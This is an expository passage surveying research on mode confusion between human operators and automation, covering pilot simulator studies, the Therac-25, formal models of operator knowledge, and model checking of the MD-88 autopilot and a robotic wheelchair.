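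### Twenty pilots on a flight to San Francisco

Sarter and Woods sent a questionnaire to 887 Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline, and 135 replied with descriptions of times when the automation had surprised them. Twenty-eight reports concerned mode changes that the pilot had not commanded. Most often, the automation had left vertical speed mode because a steep climb or descent had taken the airspeed out of its permitted range. The rate of climb or descent could then change dramatically. Because the questionnaire asked for surprises, the count can't show how common such surprises are. Sarter and Woods also watched ten crews learning to fly the aircraft, and keeping track of uncommanded mode changes was among the crews' most frequent problems.

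They then designed a simulator flight around these difficulties. Twenty airline pilots each made the flight, which took about an hour from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had flown the 737-300 in service and averaged about 1,000 hours in highly automated aircraft. The other six were finishing their 737-300 training. An instructor acted as the second pilot and as air traffic control, while an observer introduced failures and took notes. The experimenters asked the pilots questions during quiet parts of the flight, and a few more before and after it.

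Routine work went well. Fewer than six pilots had difficulty with tasks such as changing the route or flying a holding pattern. Questions about what the automation would do in less ordinary situations gave a different picture:

| Question | Pilots out of 20 who answered fully |
|---|---|
| How would you abort the takeoff at 40 knots? | 4 |
| Which two thrust indications will appear during the takeoff run? | 5 |
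| At what altitude does the go-around mode become available on landing? | 5 |
| What happens if you climb too steeply in vertical speed mode? | 9 |
| In what three ways can you leave approach mode after it has locked on to the runway's radio beams? | 3 |

The answer to the takeoff question depends on the autothrottle, which drives the thrust levers to takeoff power below 64 knots. If the pilot pulls the levers back at that stage without disconnecting the autothrottle, they advance again. Sixteen pilots said they would pull the levers back, reverse the thrust and brake, but did not mention the autothrottle. One of the four who did mention it thought disconnecting it was standard procedure but didn't know why it was done.

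Thirteen of the sixteen did not understand how the autothrottle works during takeoff. The other three could describe it but had not applied what they knew to the situation. Sarter and Woods called this inert knowledge. These three cases support the awareness account, because they understood the system and still lost track of what it would do. For the other thirteen, a faulty mental model explains the answer just as well. Sarter and Woods traced poor mode awareness to both faulty mental models and displays that show too little.

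The glideslope failure is better evidence, because the pilots had to notice it themselves. At about 3,000 feet on the final approach, the simulator lost the radio signal that guides the aircraft down to the runway. The glideslope indicator and the steering bars disappeared from the main attitude display, and the aircraft continued down at the same rate. Although the pilots were looking at that display, some took several minutes to realize what had happened, though Sarter and Woods didn't measure the delays exactly. They concluded that removing a symbol is a poor way to indicate a problem. The MD-88 indicated the loss of its altitude capture in the same way, by replacing "ALT" with a blank.

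Experience helped with some tasks. Five of the six trainees entered a new target at least once without activating a mode to fly to it, compared with two of the fourteen experienced pilots. On most of the other tasks, the two groups performed about the same. Some pilots were surprised by the gaps in their knowledge, and one said afterwards that he had "just never thought about this situation". Pilots who are unaware of such gaps have no particular reason to watch the display more closely in the situations they don't understand.

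Sarter and Woods objected to a common way of measuring awareness, in which experimenters stop the simulator, blank the screens and question the pilot. The pilot can learn from a question what is relevant, and so recall knowledge she wouldn't have used unprompted. Their own questions had the same problem, and probably made the pilots look more aware than they were. However, pilots answering the takeoff question were only describing the procedure, so they didn't feel the levers push forward against their hands, as they would in a real aborted takeoff. The lack of that cue tended to make them look less aware.

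### Looking without noticing

Eye trackers record where a pilot looks without anyone having to question her. *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness* warns against treating these recordings as a measure of what she knows. It cites a 2007 study by Sarter and colleagues as evidence that a pilot may look at an indication without becoming aware of it or understanding it. She may also know something she has not looked at directly. The paper recommends adding other measures, such as the pilot's own reports and her control inputs.

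A pilot who misses a mode change may therefore never have looked at the display, may have looked without taking it in, or may have read the mode label correctly without realizing what it meant for the flight. The awareness account covers all three cases, although a more conspicuous display would do little to help in the third.

Airliners also have two pilots, one of whom monitors the flight. Jarvis (2017), in *Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit*, collected eye-tracking data from Boeing 737 crews and pointed out that research had mostly studied the flying pilot, with very little attention to the monitoring pilot or the crew as a whole. The pilots in Sarter and Woods's simulator study had an instructor beside them instead of a colleague, so the results don't show how many of these errors a real crew would catch.

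Critics could object that "she lost awareness" only repeats that she missed something. Sarter and Woods partly agreed. They regarded situation awareness, which includes mode awareness, as a label for several mental activities, including directing attention and simulating what will happen next. They wanted researchers to study those activities and thought searching for the right definition would achieve little. Two later groups still looked for exact definitions.

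### What an operator is in a position to know

Moses and Shamo (2013), in *A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems*, borrowed a logic of knowledge that computer scientists use for networks of machines. Its basic notion is the operator's local state, which contains all the information she has at a given moment. If her local state is the same in two situations, she can't tell them apart. She knows a fact if it is true in every situation that she can't tell apart from the actual one. With *K* for "the operator knows", φ for the fact, and *s* for the actual situation:

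*K*φ holds in *s* if and only if φ holds in every situation *s*′ in which her local state is the same as in *s*.

When Degani was driving at 60 miles an hour, everything looked and felt the same whether the cruise control was off or set to 40. When he lifted his foot off the accelerator, the car would glide into the curve only if the cruise control was off. By this definition, he didn't know that the car would glide, no matter how sure he was.

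The definition suits computers better than people. It implies that an operator knows everything that follows from what she knows, and by that standard a chess player would know the outcome after the first move. It also leaves no room for false beliefs, because the actual situation is always one of those that she can't rule out. Moses and Shamo therefore added a second notion, bounded knowledge, which the operator arrives at in three steps:

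1. She takes in what the interface shows. On final approach, for example, a pilot sees that the flaps are not fully extended and the landing gear is up.
2. She draws conclusions that need no effort. The aircraft is not ready to land.
3. She applies the rules in her mental model once. An aircraft on final approach has to be ready to land, so she must break off the approach.

The operator makes only one round of deductions, since she can't work through long chains of reasoning under time pressure. Her conclusions can be false, for instance if an indicator is broken or one of her rules is wrong.

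Moses and Shamo call bounded knowledge sound if everything the operator knows in this sense is true. They call it adequate if it is sound and she also knows that something is wrong whenever the system is in an unacceptable state. To illustrate inadequate knowledge, they imagine an aircraft whose only indicator for the wheels is a "wheels up" light. The light is off both when the wheels are locked down and when they are still moving, so the pilot can't tell whether it is safe to land.

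They proved that, in a sound system, if the operator knows something in the bounded sense, she also knows it in the strict sense. Designers can use the theorem in reverse. If an acceptable and an unacceptable situation give the operator the same information, she can't know in the strict sense that the second is unacceptable, so no set of true rules can give her that knowledge. The designer has to change the machine or what it displays.

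### The Therac-25

Their case study is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine that gave six people massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. In two of these accidents, the operator entered the treatment data, went back to change one or more values, and started the treatment. She worked so quickly that the machine never registered the change. The screen showed the new values while the machine treated the patient with the old ones.

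Moses and Shamo compared two possible histories:

| | What the operator does | Which data the machine processes | What the operator sees at the end | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change registered | Enters data, changes them, starts treatment | The original data, then the changed data | Changed data entered, machine treating | As she specified |
| Change missed | Enters data, changes them, starts treatment | Only the original data | Changed data entered, machine treating | Not as she specified |

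The operator has the same information at the end of both histories, but only the second is dangerous. The theorem therefore implies that her knowledge could not be both sound and adequate with this design. Moses and Shamo proposed that the machine show whether it has processed the data, for example by turning the "ready" indication red after a change until processing is complete. She could then tell the two histories apart before starting the treatment.

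Moses and Shamo acknowledged that the case was easy because investigators had already found the faults. Their analysis is also much better at showing what an operator can't know than what she does know. She can't distinguish two situations that look the same, but she may also fail to notice when they look different. Moses and Shamo assume that she perceives the display correctly and draws her conclusions at once. Sarter and Woods's pilots had a display that changed when the glideslope signal failed, and some of them didn't notice for minutes.

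### How often a driver is likely to be wrong

Even when an operator could tell the difference, she will sometimes be mistaken. Janssen, Boyle, Kun and colleagues (2019), in *A Hidden Markov Framework to Capture Human–Machine Interaction in Automated Vehicles*, proposed a way to calculate how often. In a hidden Markov model, a system moves among states, and the probability of each next state depends only on the present one. An observer sees only signals, which each state produces with its own probabilities. Here, the hidden states are the car's modes, and the signals are the driver's beliefs about who is responsible for what.

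Janssen and colleagues distinguish two errors. In a miss, the driver believes the automation is on when it is off, and fails to act. In a false alarm, she believes she has to act although the automation is on.

Suppose a car has a steering function that sometimes drops out, and each time step is one minute. This example uses invented numbers because Janssen and colleagues said nobody had yet estimated the real ones.

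| Mode now | Chance that the car steers in the next minute | Chance that the driver has to steer in the next minute | Chance that she now believes the car is steering | Chance that she now believes she has to steer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The car steers | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| The driver has to steer | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

If the car is steering now, the chance of a miss one minute later is 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5 percent. After two minutes, the chance that the driver has to steer is 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.0875, so the chance of a miss is about 0.9 percent. In the long run, she has to steer 20 percent of the time, so misses take up 0.20 × 0.10, or 2 percent, of the drive, and false alarms take up 0.80 × 0.02, or 1.6 percent. The misses would leave the car with nobody steering for a little over a minute in each hour.

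The example also has a weakness. The driver's belief in each minute depends only on the mode in that minute, so while the mode stays the same, a driver who is wrong now is no more likely to be wrong a minute later than a driver who is right. Real confusion lasts longer, as when Degani was wrong about his cruise control for miles, until the car jolted.

Janssen and colleagues partly avoid this problem by dividing modes according to how the car entered them. They describe a Tesla Model S in which one pull of a lever started adaptive cruise control, which adjusts the speed to the traffic ahead, and two quick pulls also started automatic steering. If the car registered only one of two pulls, the driver might think it was steering when it wasn't. If she turned the wheel to take over, automatic steering switched off but cruise control stayed on, and she might think she had full control. The car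 is in adaptive cruise control in both cases, as it is when she chooses that mode on purpose, but Janssen and colleagues treat these as three separate modes because the driver is likely to believe something different in each. A false belief can last as long as the car stays in the mode, unless something such as a bend in the road shows her that the car isn't following its lane.

They call a driver with a false alarm "over-prepared", which suggests that a miss is the dangerous one of the two errors. Degani's case was a false alarm by their definition, since the cruise control was on, but he was unprepared for what the car did.

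### What the MD-88 captain didn't know

On the awareness account, the captain's confusion began slightly earlier than on the goals-and-tasks account. Both consistency requirements still held when the autopilot began to level off, a tenth of a second before he turned the vertical speed wheel. But if he still believed the aircraft was climbing with the capture armed, his belief was already false. Turning the wheel would have been harmless in the mode he had in mind, but in the actual mode it cancelled the level-off. The awareness account can therefore explain why he cancelled a task he still wanted, while the goals-and-tasks account describes his situation afterwards.

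Anticipation matters to mode awareness because nobody can read a display in a tenth of a second. If awareness meant knowing the current mode at every instant, every pilot would lose it many times on each flight. The captain could have expected the autopilot to begin levelling off at about that altitude.

On this account, false beliefs also matter when they do no harm at first. For example, while the capture is still armed, a captain may have forgotten that he pressed IAS. His next input may then be wrong, because he will choose it for a mode that the aircraft isn't in.

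The two formal versions treat the cancellation differently. Janssen and colleagues would call it a miss, because the captain relied on a function that was no longer active. In Moses and Shamo's strict sense, he knew nothing was armed, if the blank window counts as part of his information. To represent his mistake, an analyst has to use bounded knowledge and give him either an out-of-date reading of the display or no rule about what the blank means.

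The analyst also has to decide whether the aircraft was in an unacceptable state, which Moses and Shamo leave to be defined for each application. For the Therac-25, they chose a state in which the machine treats the patient without having processed the operator's changes. The MD-88's autopilot had processed the captain's input and was climbing at the rate he had selected. The state was unacceptable only because the captain wanted to stop climbing at 5,000 feet, and an analyst can't learn that from the autopilot's mode or from the captain's beliefs about it.

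## Mode confusion as a mismatch between the machine and the mental model

On the third account, mode confusion arises when a machine behaves differently from what its operator's mental model predicts. If no sensible model predicts the machine correctly, the fault is in the design, and designers can look for it before anyone flies. The MD-88's designers could have discovered in this way that the autopilot would cancel the level-off for any pilot who turned the vertical speed wheel a moment too late, whatever that pilot knew or wanted.

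The usual way to look for mode confusion is to build a prototype and have test pilots fly it in a simulator. A test pilot resembles an airline pilot more than any mathematical model does, but can fly only enough missions to cover a small part of the possible interactions between pilot and automation. Rushby proposed using a very simple model of the pilot instead and checking every possible sequence of events. He pointed out that in the design of computer hardware and communication protocols, a complete search of a simplified model generally finds more problems than partial testing of the real system. He meant the search to supplement experiments with pilots, partly because it could find some problems earlier and more cheaply.

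### Comparing two state machines

A state machine is always in one of a set of states and moves between them when events occur. The method describes both the automation and the operator's mental model as state machines, gives them the same events, and looks for a sequence of events after which they no longer match.

*Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions* (Bredereke and Lankenau, 2004) illustrates the mismatch with an imaginary device that accepts the inputs *a* and *b* and responds with *x*, *y* or *z*. The device has four modes, but the user's model of it has only three.

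| Inputs | What the device does | What the user expects |
|---|---|---|
| *a, a, a, a* | *x, y, z, x* | *x, y, z, x* |
| *a, b, a, a* | *x, y, z, z* | *x, y, z, x* |

In the second row, the device enters the mode missing from the user's model when she presses *b*. It still responds to that input and the next one as she expects. The fourth input surprises her, two steps after the device and her model stopped matching, so she might well blame the wrong button.

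A program called a model checker can do the search. The analyst describes the possible states and the rules for moving between them, and adds a property that should always hold, in this case that the machine and the mental model agree. The program applies every rule it can from the starting state, then does the same from each new state until it runs out of new states or reaches one that violates the property. If it finds a violation, it prints the sequence of events that led there, called a counterexample. If it finds none, it has proved the property for the system as described.

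The search works only if the number of states is finite and not too large, so analysts leave out detail. To study a level-off, Rushby needed to know whether the aircraft was near the selected altitude or had reached it, but not its height in feet. His description even allowed impossible sequences, such as reaching an altitude before getting near it. These extra sequences can produce false alarms, but they can't make the search miss a disagreement, because a stricter description would only remove sequences from the search.

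### Four versions of the MD-88 autopilot

Rushby described the autopilot with two variables. One is the vertical mode, which can be vertical speed, IAS, altitude capture or altitude hold. The other records whether the capture is armed. The pilot can select any of the modes except altitude capture, and can press a button that arms or disarms the capture. The other two events are the aircraft nearing the selected altitude and reaching it. If the capture is armed when the aircraft nears that altitude, the autopilot enters altitude capture mode and disarms the capture.

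The mental model has a single variable, which records whether the pilot expects the aircraft to stop at the selected altitude. Pressing the capture button turns this expectation on or off, and arriving at the altitude turns it off. Getting near the altitude or choosing another way to climb doesn't change it. Rushby derived this model from two beliefs a pilot could plausibly hold. The first is that the vertical mode controls how the aircraft climbs, while the capture controls whether the climb has a limit. The second is that the capture, once armed, stays armed until the aircraft arrives, unless the pilot disarms it. Such a pilot may know that altitude capture mode exists and regard it as a detail of how the level-off works.

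The two descriptions agree as long as this holds, with ⇔ for "exactly when" and ∨ for "or":

the pilot expects a level-off ⇔ (the capture is armed ∨ the autopilot is in altitude capture mode)

Rushby ran the search with Murφ, a program from Stanford University. In 0.24 seconds, the program found a violation in which the pilot arms the capture, the aircraft gets near the altitude, and the pilot then selects vertical speed. The captain's simulated flight followed the same sequence. The disagreement begins at the third event, because until then the autopilot is still levelling off as the pilot expects. The confusion also starts at that event in the goals-and-tasks account.

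Nancy Leveson, a software safety researcher, and Everett Palmer had already found the same flaw by examining a formal specification by hand. They suggested keeping the capture armed until the autopilot enters altitude hold. Rushby added this repair to his description and reran the program, but he had to make two further changes before it found no more flaws.

| Version of the autopilot | Sequence the program found | Disagreement |
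|---|---|---|
| Original | Arm the capture, get near the altitude, select vertical speed | The pilot expects a level-off, but the climb has no limit |
| Capture stays armed until altitude hold | Arm the capture, select altitude hold | The pilot expects the capture to stay armed, but the autopilot has disarmed it |
| Selecting altitude hold no longer disarms the capture | Arm the capture, get near the altitude, press the capture button again | The pilot thinks she has cancelled the level-off, but the aircraft levels off anyway |
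| The capture button has no effect during the level-off | None | None |

The repair caused the second disagreement. A pilot who paused at an intermediate altitude on the way up would have lost her capture, which didn't happen in the original design. Rushby found the same problem in the specification by Leveson and Palmer, who had warned that their repair might interfere with other things the designers wanted, but they missed this problem when checking by hand.

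The last version has seven states. Four modes, each with the capture armed or disarmed, would make eight, but this version has no state in which the aircraft levels off with the capture disarmed.

Rushby said he had no idea whether his description matched the real autopilot, so the result doesn't show how to fix an MD-88. The clean run also depends on a convenient assumption that the pilot knows when pressing the capture button has no effect. In the final version, pressing it during the level-off changes neither the autopilot nor her expectation, but nothing in the description explains how she would know that the autopilot hadn't changed.

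### A pilot who forgets

Up to this point, the imaginary pilot had a perfect memory. Rushby then added an event called "whoops", which can occur at any time and reverses her expectation. The program found many disagreements. He then gave the cockpit a light that was on exactly when the capture was armed, and had the pilot check it before each action and update her expectation to match. He also relaxed the property so that her expectation had to be right only after her own actions, when she needs to predict their consequences. With these changes, the program found no violation.

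This adds part of the awareness account to the comparison, since a pilot with the right rules can still be wrong about which state the machine is in. But Rushby's pilot always looks at the light and reads it correctly, unlike the pilots in Sarter and Woods's simulator who were slow to notice the lost glideslope signal. Rushby acknowledged that his method does not cover excessive demands on an operator's attention or difficulty in recalling the right model.

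The method has other uses that don't depend on attention. An analyst can write an instruction manual as a state machine and compare it with the equipment. She can check the model a pilot has learned on the A320 against the A340 to find what a conversion course should cover. She can also look for the smallest mental model that accurately tracks a machine's behavior. Rushby suggested that if even that model needs many states, the machine may be too complicated for people to operate reliably.

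Gelman, Feigh and Rushby (2013) later combined model checking with computer simulation, again to find automation surprises early in design (*Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation*).

### How much a display has to show

An operator needs to predict only some of what her machine does. In *Some Formal Aspects of Human-Automation Interaction*, Degani, Heymann and colleagues (2000) asked how much she needs to predict for a particular purpose. They considered the machine, the operator's model of it, the display and what they called the task specification. The task specification states a condition that the operator has to bring about or maintain, so it is closer to a goal than to a task.

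To test an interface, they run the machine and the operator's model side by side, connected by the events that the operator can observe. The interface and model are adequate if two conditions hold:

1. The model blocks nothing. Whenever the machine can make a transition that the operator can observe, her model has a transition to match it.
2. The result isn't ambiguous for the task. The same event, seen from the same point in her model, never leads to outcomes that differ in a way that matters for the specification.

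If the first condition fails, the model is wrong whatever the operator wants to do. If only the second fails, the model is not detailed enough.

Their smallest example is a machine with four states and the buttons α, β and γ. State 4 is dangerous. The operator may press any button at any time as long as the machine never enters state 4. The buttons have these effects:

| Present state | α | β | γ |
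|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Leads to danger | Safe | Safe |
| 2 | Safe | Leads to danger | Safe |
| 3 | Safe | Leads to danger | Safe |

Suppose the display has one green light, which is on in states 1, 2 and 3. The light is always accurate, but the operator can't use it to decide whether to press β, which is safe in state 1 but would take her into danger in state 2. The second condition therefore fails. Displaying the exact state would solve the problem, but it would show more than she needs, since the same buttons are safe in states 2 and 3. Two labels are enough, one for state 1 and one for states 2 and 3 together. Degani and colleagues outline a general procedure of this kind, which starts with the coarsest grouping of states and splits the groups only until the ambiguity disappears. The first condition would fail if the operator's manual left out the transition from state 1 to state 4.

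Whether the display and the operator's mental model are adequate depends on the specification. In another of their examples, pressing a button takes a machine to state 5 by one of several routes, and a hidden condition determines whether it passes through state 3. An operator who only has to reach state 5 can ignore the condition, but one who has to go through state 3 needs to see the condition displayed before she presses the button. She also needs to know that the condition exists, or the display won't help her.

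Degani and colleagues applied the two conditions to the autopilot of a modern airliner. They worked out its behaviour in extensive simulator sessions and took the pilot's model from the manufacturer's training manuals. The specification was that the pilot must always be able to tell whether the aircraft will eventually level off at the selected altitude.

The second condition failed for a pilot who changes the selected altitude during a level-off. Suppose an aircraft climbing to 10,000 feet began its level-off at 9,200 feet and is now passing 9,600. If the pilot selects 9,400 feet, the autopilot will capture that altitude. If she selects 9,000 feet, it will keep climbing without a limit. The outcome depends on whether the new altitude is above or below the one at which the level-off began. The manuals say that selecting any altitude below the aircraft's present one cancels the capture, which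 is wrong for 9,400 feet. No display kept a record of the 9,200 feet, so even a pilot who knew the true rule could apply it only if she had noted the altitude when the level-off began.

They also cite a pilot's report to NASA's incident reporting system. The crew were climbing to 27,000 feet and had passed 26,500 when a controller told them to descend to 24,000. The aircraft had begun to level off, but the first officer's new selection cancelled the level-off. The aircraft kept climbing at about 300 feet a minute, and neither pilot noticed until the controller asked for their altitude at 28,500 feet. The report shows that the trap exists in service, but it isn't an example of the error in the manuals, because their rule gives the right prediction when the selected altitude is below the aircraft, as 24,000 feet was. The crew either didn't know the rule or didn't apply it, and such a slow climb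 was easy to miss.

### A definition that allows for ignorance

Leveson's group and Degani's group ask that the machine and the operator's mental model match in both directions. Bredereke and Lankenau thought this was stricter than necessary. Their motto is that the user must not be surprised, and a user who knows she can't predict something isn't surprised by the outcome.

She can be surprised in two ways. The machine may do something that her model rules out, or it may fail to do something that her model says must happen. The mathematical relation that excludes both is called failures refinement. A trace is a sequence of events that a system can produce. A failure is a pair (*s*, *X*), which means that after the trace *s* the system may refuse every event in the set *X*. With *P* for the machine, *M* for the mental model and ⊆ for "is contained in", *P* refines *M* if:

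traces(*P*) ⊆ traces(*M*) and failures(*P*) ⊆ failures(*M*)

Bredereke and Lankenau mention a telephone that, after the user dials, must produce either the busy tone or the tone indicating that the other phone is ringing. The user's mental model allows either tone, so a phone that produces one of them matches her model, even though she couldn't have predicted which it would be. If her own phone starts ringing instead, it has produced a trace that is not in her model. If it stays silent, it has refused both tones. Her model allows it to refuse either one, but not both together, so this failure is not in the model.

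Degani's group would count her uncertainty as a defect. Bredereke and Lankenau agreed that uncertainty can do harm, since an operator who must follow several possibilities at once may lose track of them. They classed that as a further error, not as mode confusion. They recommended that designers remove unpredictable choices by making the machine announce them.

The definition applies this relation to what the user perceives of the machine and what she expects to perceive, because events that never reach her can't correct her expectations. Mode confusion occurs exactly when the safety-relevant part of what she perceives is not a refinement of the safety-relevant part of what she expects. A mismatch in behaviour that doesn't matter for safety is only an automation surprise.

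The comparison leaves out details that don't matter for safety, for three reasons. An operator in a difficult situation simplifies her own model to what matters, so the machine's description has to be at the same level before anyone can compare them. The full descriptions are also far too large for the program to search. And without some simplification, almost every difference would count as a difference of mode. *A Rigorous View of Mode Confusion* (Bredereke and Lankenau, 2002) gives the example of a wheelchair about to steer at 30 degrees and one about to steer at 35. The two are in different states, but if either angle avoids the obstacle, they are in the same mode. The drawback is that somebody has to decide in advance what matters for safety, and the quality of the result depends on that decision.

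A mismatch can enter at each point in the comparison, which gives four causes of mode confusion:

- **Wrong knowledge.** The user has learned a false rule about the machine, or has never learned the true one. The pilots in Sarter and Woods's study who misunderstood the autothrottle are an example.
- **Wrong simplification.** She knows the rule but leaves it out of the working model that she uses under pressure. A pilot who knows about altitude capture mode and treats it as a technical detail would be an example.
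- **Wrong observation.** An event escapes her because she can't see it, or because she is too busy to take it in.
- **Wrong processing.** Her model is right but she loses her place in it. Degani knew how his cruise control worked and forgot that it was on.

The last two causes include much of what the awareness account describes. Bredereke and Lankenau's category of wrong observation also includes selective perception, which Rachid Hourizi and Peter Johnson regard as the real problem behind mode confusion.

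### A wheelchair and its designer

Bredereke and Lankenau tested their definition on Rolland, a powered wheelchair at the University of Bremen. The user steers with a joystick, and software brakes or steers around obstacles. When the software takes over, it makes an indirect mode change. The designers had already dealt with one consequence of this by making the wheelchair turn back to its original heading after passing an obstacle, so a user who keeps the joystick pointing forward doesn't end up going the wrong way.

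They wrote separate specifications of the wheelchair and of a user's mental model. The simplified versions came to about 720 lines. For example, they grouped speeds between −42 and 84 centimetres a second into standing still, slow and fast. The user was Lankenau himself, who had read the wheelchair's source code but drove the wheelchair by intuition. He wrote down his mental model before the two of them worked out the wheelchair's real behaviour from the code.

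They found three problems. They noticed the first before they ran the program, when they had to write down what the user can see. When the wheelchair turns, its back swings out and can hit an object beside it, behind the user's head. The wheelchair detects the object and brakes, but the user can't see why. They proposed a light to show when the software is avoiding an obstacle.

The second problem the program found arises because the user's senses work at different speeds. A user can push the joystick forward and then to the right before she feels the wheelchair accelerate, so for a moment it seems not to have responded. Bredereke and Lankenau thought this was harmless at 6 kilometres an hour, but they expected the same problem in any system whose operator combines several senses, including a cockpit with many panels.

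The third was an error in Lankenau's knowledge. He believed that the wheels always straighten when the wheelchair stops, but the user can turn them at a standstill. A driver in front of an obstacle who doesn't know this will turn while moving, and the wider curve may make her hit it.

After they had dealt with these problems, the program searched about 100,000 states and found no more. Most of the corrections were to the description of the user. They taught Lankenau how the steering behaves at a standstill, changed his model of his own eyesight, and assumed that his senses were fast enough. The proof therefore shows that the wheelchair is free of mode confusion only for someone who knows what he now knows. Still, it is striking that Lankenau had a false belief about how the wheelchair steers, since he had worked on it and read its code.

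### Design features that invite confusion

Designers can also look for potential mode confusion without describing a mental model, by checking for features that have confused people before. Leveson and her colleagues drew up six categories of such features from Sarter and Woods's research. Rodriguez, Zimmerman and colleagues, in *Identifying Mode Confusion Potential in Software Design*, list the categories and apply them to a flight management system loosely modelled on the MD-11 airliner's. They invented many of the system's details, so their findings don't apply to the real aircraft.

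| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Ambiguous interface | One window shows either a vertical speed or a flight path angle, and the two look alike |
| Inconsistent behaviour | When the message "ADD DRAG" appears, the pilot has to extend the speed brakes, but "REDUCE DRAG" requires nothing from her |
| Indirect mode change | The aircraft exceeds a speed limit during a descent, and the automation levels it off |
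| Lack of feedback | The mode display stays the same when this happens |
| Limits on the operator's authority | A protection meant to prevent a hazard blocks a manoeuvre that the pilot needs in an emergency |
| Unintended side effect | On the MD-88, adjusting the rate of climb cancels the level-off |

The third and fourth rows belong to one scenario. In Rodriguez and colleagues' system, the automation stops the descent if the aircraft is too fast 750 feet above the altitude where a speed limit begins, and resumes it when the speed is three knots below the limit. The pilot sees a message that she has exceeded the limit, but nothing about the change of mode. They suggested adding "stop descent" and "begin descent" messages, which would keep the indirect mode change but make it easier to notice.

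The categories overlap, and finding a feature on the list doesn't prove that it will confuse anyone. Rodriguez and colleagues left that judgement to human factors specialists. Joshi, Miller and Heimdahl (2003), in *Mode Confusion Analysis of a Flight Guidance System Using Formal Methods*, called indirect mode changes a natural consequence of delegating tasks to automation. Removing them all would also remove the reason for having automation. For example, a pilot who delegates a level-off wants the autopilot to change modes at the right moment.

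Joshi and colleagues used computers to search for several of these features in a representative flight guidance system, the part of an autopilot that compares where the aircraft is with where it should be and computes the corrections. Lüttgen and Carreno (1999), in *Analyzing Mode Confusion via Model Checking*, had earlier applied model checking to such a system as part of a NASA initiative. Joshi and colleagues added a way to explore a specification by making claims about it that were probably false.

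Joshi and colleagues wanted to know, for example, every way into a mode called ROLL. Pilots never select it directly. It becomes active by default when another mode ends, and a panel of engineers, pilots and human factors specialists had picked it as one that could catch a crew unprepared. The researchers started with nineteen known ways into ROLL, but when they tried to prove that each one led there, they often found exceptions. For instance, pressing a certain switch while the mode displays were off led to ROLL unless a pilot pressed the heading switch at the same moment. They then tried to prove that there were no other ways in, and found two more when the proof failed. None of the twenty-one seemed surprising afterwards, yet people who knew the specification well had been unable to list them all.

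They examined buttons in the same way, claiming that a button had only its main effect and collecting the exceptions. One switch turns on the flight director, which shows steering guidance on the pilot's display. If the mode labels are off, pressing the switch turns them on. If they are on, pressing it turns them off, except when the pilot's own flight director is off, the aircraft is flying too fast, the autopilot is engaged, or the other pilot's flight director is on. Even the people who wrote the specification found such effects hard to predict.

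The last exception exposed what Joshi and colleagues call a hidden mode, in which the machine responds differently to an input without indicating this to the operator. The pilot has to look across at her colleague's display to see whether the other flight director is on. Joshi and colleagues doubted that this would confuse many pilots, but the same procedure would find more serious cases. They also proved that any two configurations of modes on a pilot's own side produce different displays, but the proof leaves out the other pilot's flight director, so it doesn't rule out the hidden mode.

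Byrnes and Sturton (2019), in *Finding Safety-Critical Causes of Mode Confusion Using Model Checking*, looked for similar ambiguities in a specification for vehicle automation. Twenty-three transitions were not deterministic, so two manufacturers could follow the specification and build systems that behave differently. A driver who changes cars could encounter these differences even if each car's display were perfect. Fifty-two transitions violated at least one of the paper's requirements for telling the driver what the system is doing.

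Leveson's group has since looked for sources of mode confusion beyond the specification. In *System theoretic process analysis for identification of sources of mode confusion* (2023), Bishop, Harrington and colleagues adapted a hazard analysis method that also covers organizations and their safety culture. They still trace mode confusion to inaccurate mental models, which lead operators to take the wrong control actions.

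### Mental models that nobody can read

All these comparisons need a description of the operator's mental model, which nobody can observe directly. Bredereke and Lankenau conceded that getting a model from an individual is notoriously difficult and expensive. People learn and forget, so their models keep changing. An operator's general knowledge of a machine also differs from the simplified model she uses during a task, and she may say one thing in an interview and act on another.

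Rushby replies that he doesn't need any particular operator's mental model, because he is looking for error-prone designs. For that, it is enough to test the machine against plausible models, which training materials or human factors specialists can suggest. In a later paper that Bredereke and Lankenau quote, he argued that most recorded automation surprises come from automation so badly designed that no plausible model could represent it accurately, rather than from an operator's peculiar misconception.

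Bredereke and Lankenau themselves reply more modestly that an imperfect description is still useful, because a problem found in one person's model may recur in other people's. A model taken from a training manual is even better, since it is relevant to most people who trained with the manual.

Both replies work well for finding faults but much less well for ruling them out. If a plausible model fails on the MD-88, the designers have something to investigate, even if no captain ever held exactly that model. If the program finds nothing, they know only that this one model is safe. Bredereke and Lankenau accept this limit and say the question has to be asked again whenever the user's model changes.

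Pizziol and colleagues' simulator test with ten pilots shows how much this limit matters. Comparing the machine with a mental model based on the pilots' training would have shown no mismatch, yet most of those who faced the unwanted climb didn't notice it. Their knowledge was correct, and the confusion came from one of the other causes on Bredereke and Lankenau's list, which can't be identified from a manual.

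### Whether the models contain goals

Rushby deliberately left out the pilot's goals. Leveson and Palmer had described the captain as expecting that arming the capture would eventually lead the aircraft to reach the altitude and stay there, which comes close to stating his goal. Rushby objected that a program could check this expectation only if the description also covered climbing and altitude, and that the expectation would need an exception for a pilot who disarms the capture herself. He found it simpler to compare the machine's modes with the modes the pilot has in mind.

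His variable for the pilot's expectation partly represents a goal, since it records that she has delegated the level-off and is counting on it. It doesn't record why she delegated it or whether she still wants it. Suppose a controller clears the captain to 8,000 feet during the climb to 5,000, and the captain forgets to enter the new altitude. The autopilot will level off at 5,000 feet, and a pilot who thought about it would predict that. The machine and the mental model agree, so the program finds no mismatch, although the autopilot's task no longer serves the captain's goal.

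Bredereke and Lankenau's definition has the same gap. A telephone that gave the busy tone after every call would never surprise the user in their sense, because her mental model always allowed for that tone. The telephone would satisfy the definition even though she could never reach anyone.

Degani and colleagues come closer to representing the operator's goals with their task specification. It can require the aircraft to stop at the right altitude or the machine to stay out of state 4, and it determines which differences the operator must be able to see. But the analyst writes it once and it stays fixed throughout the comparison, so it doesn't cover an operator who changes her mind halfway.

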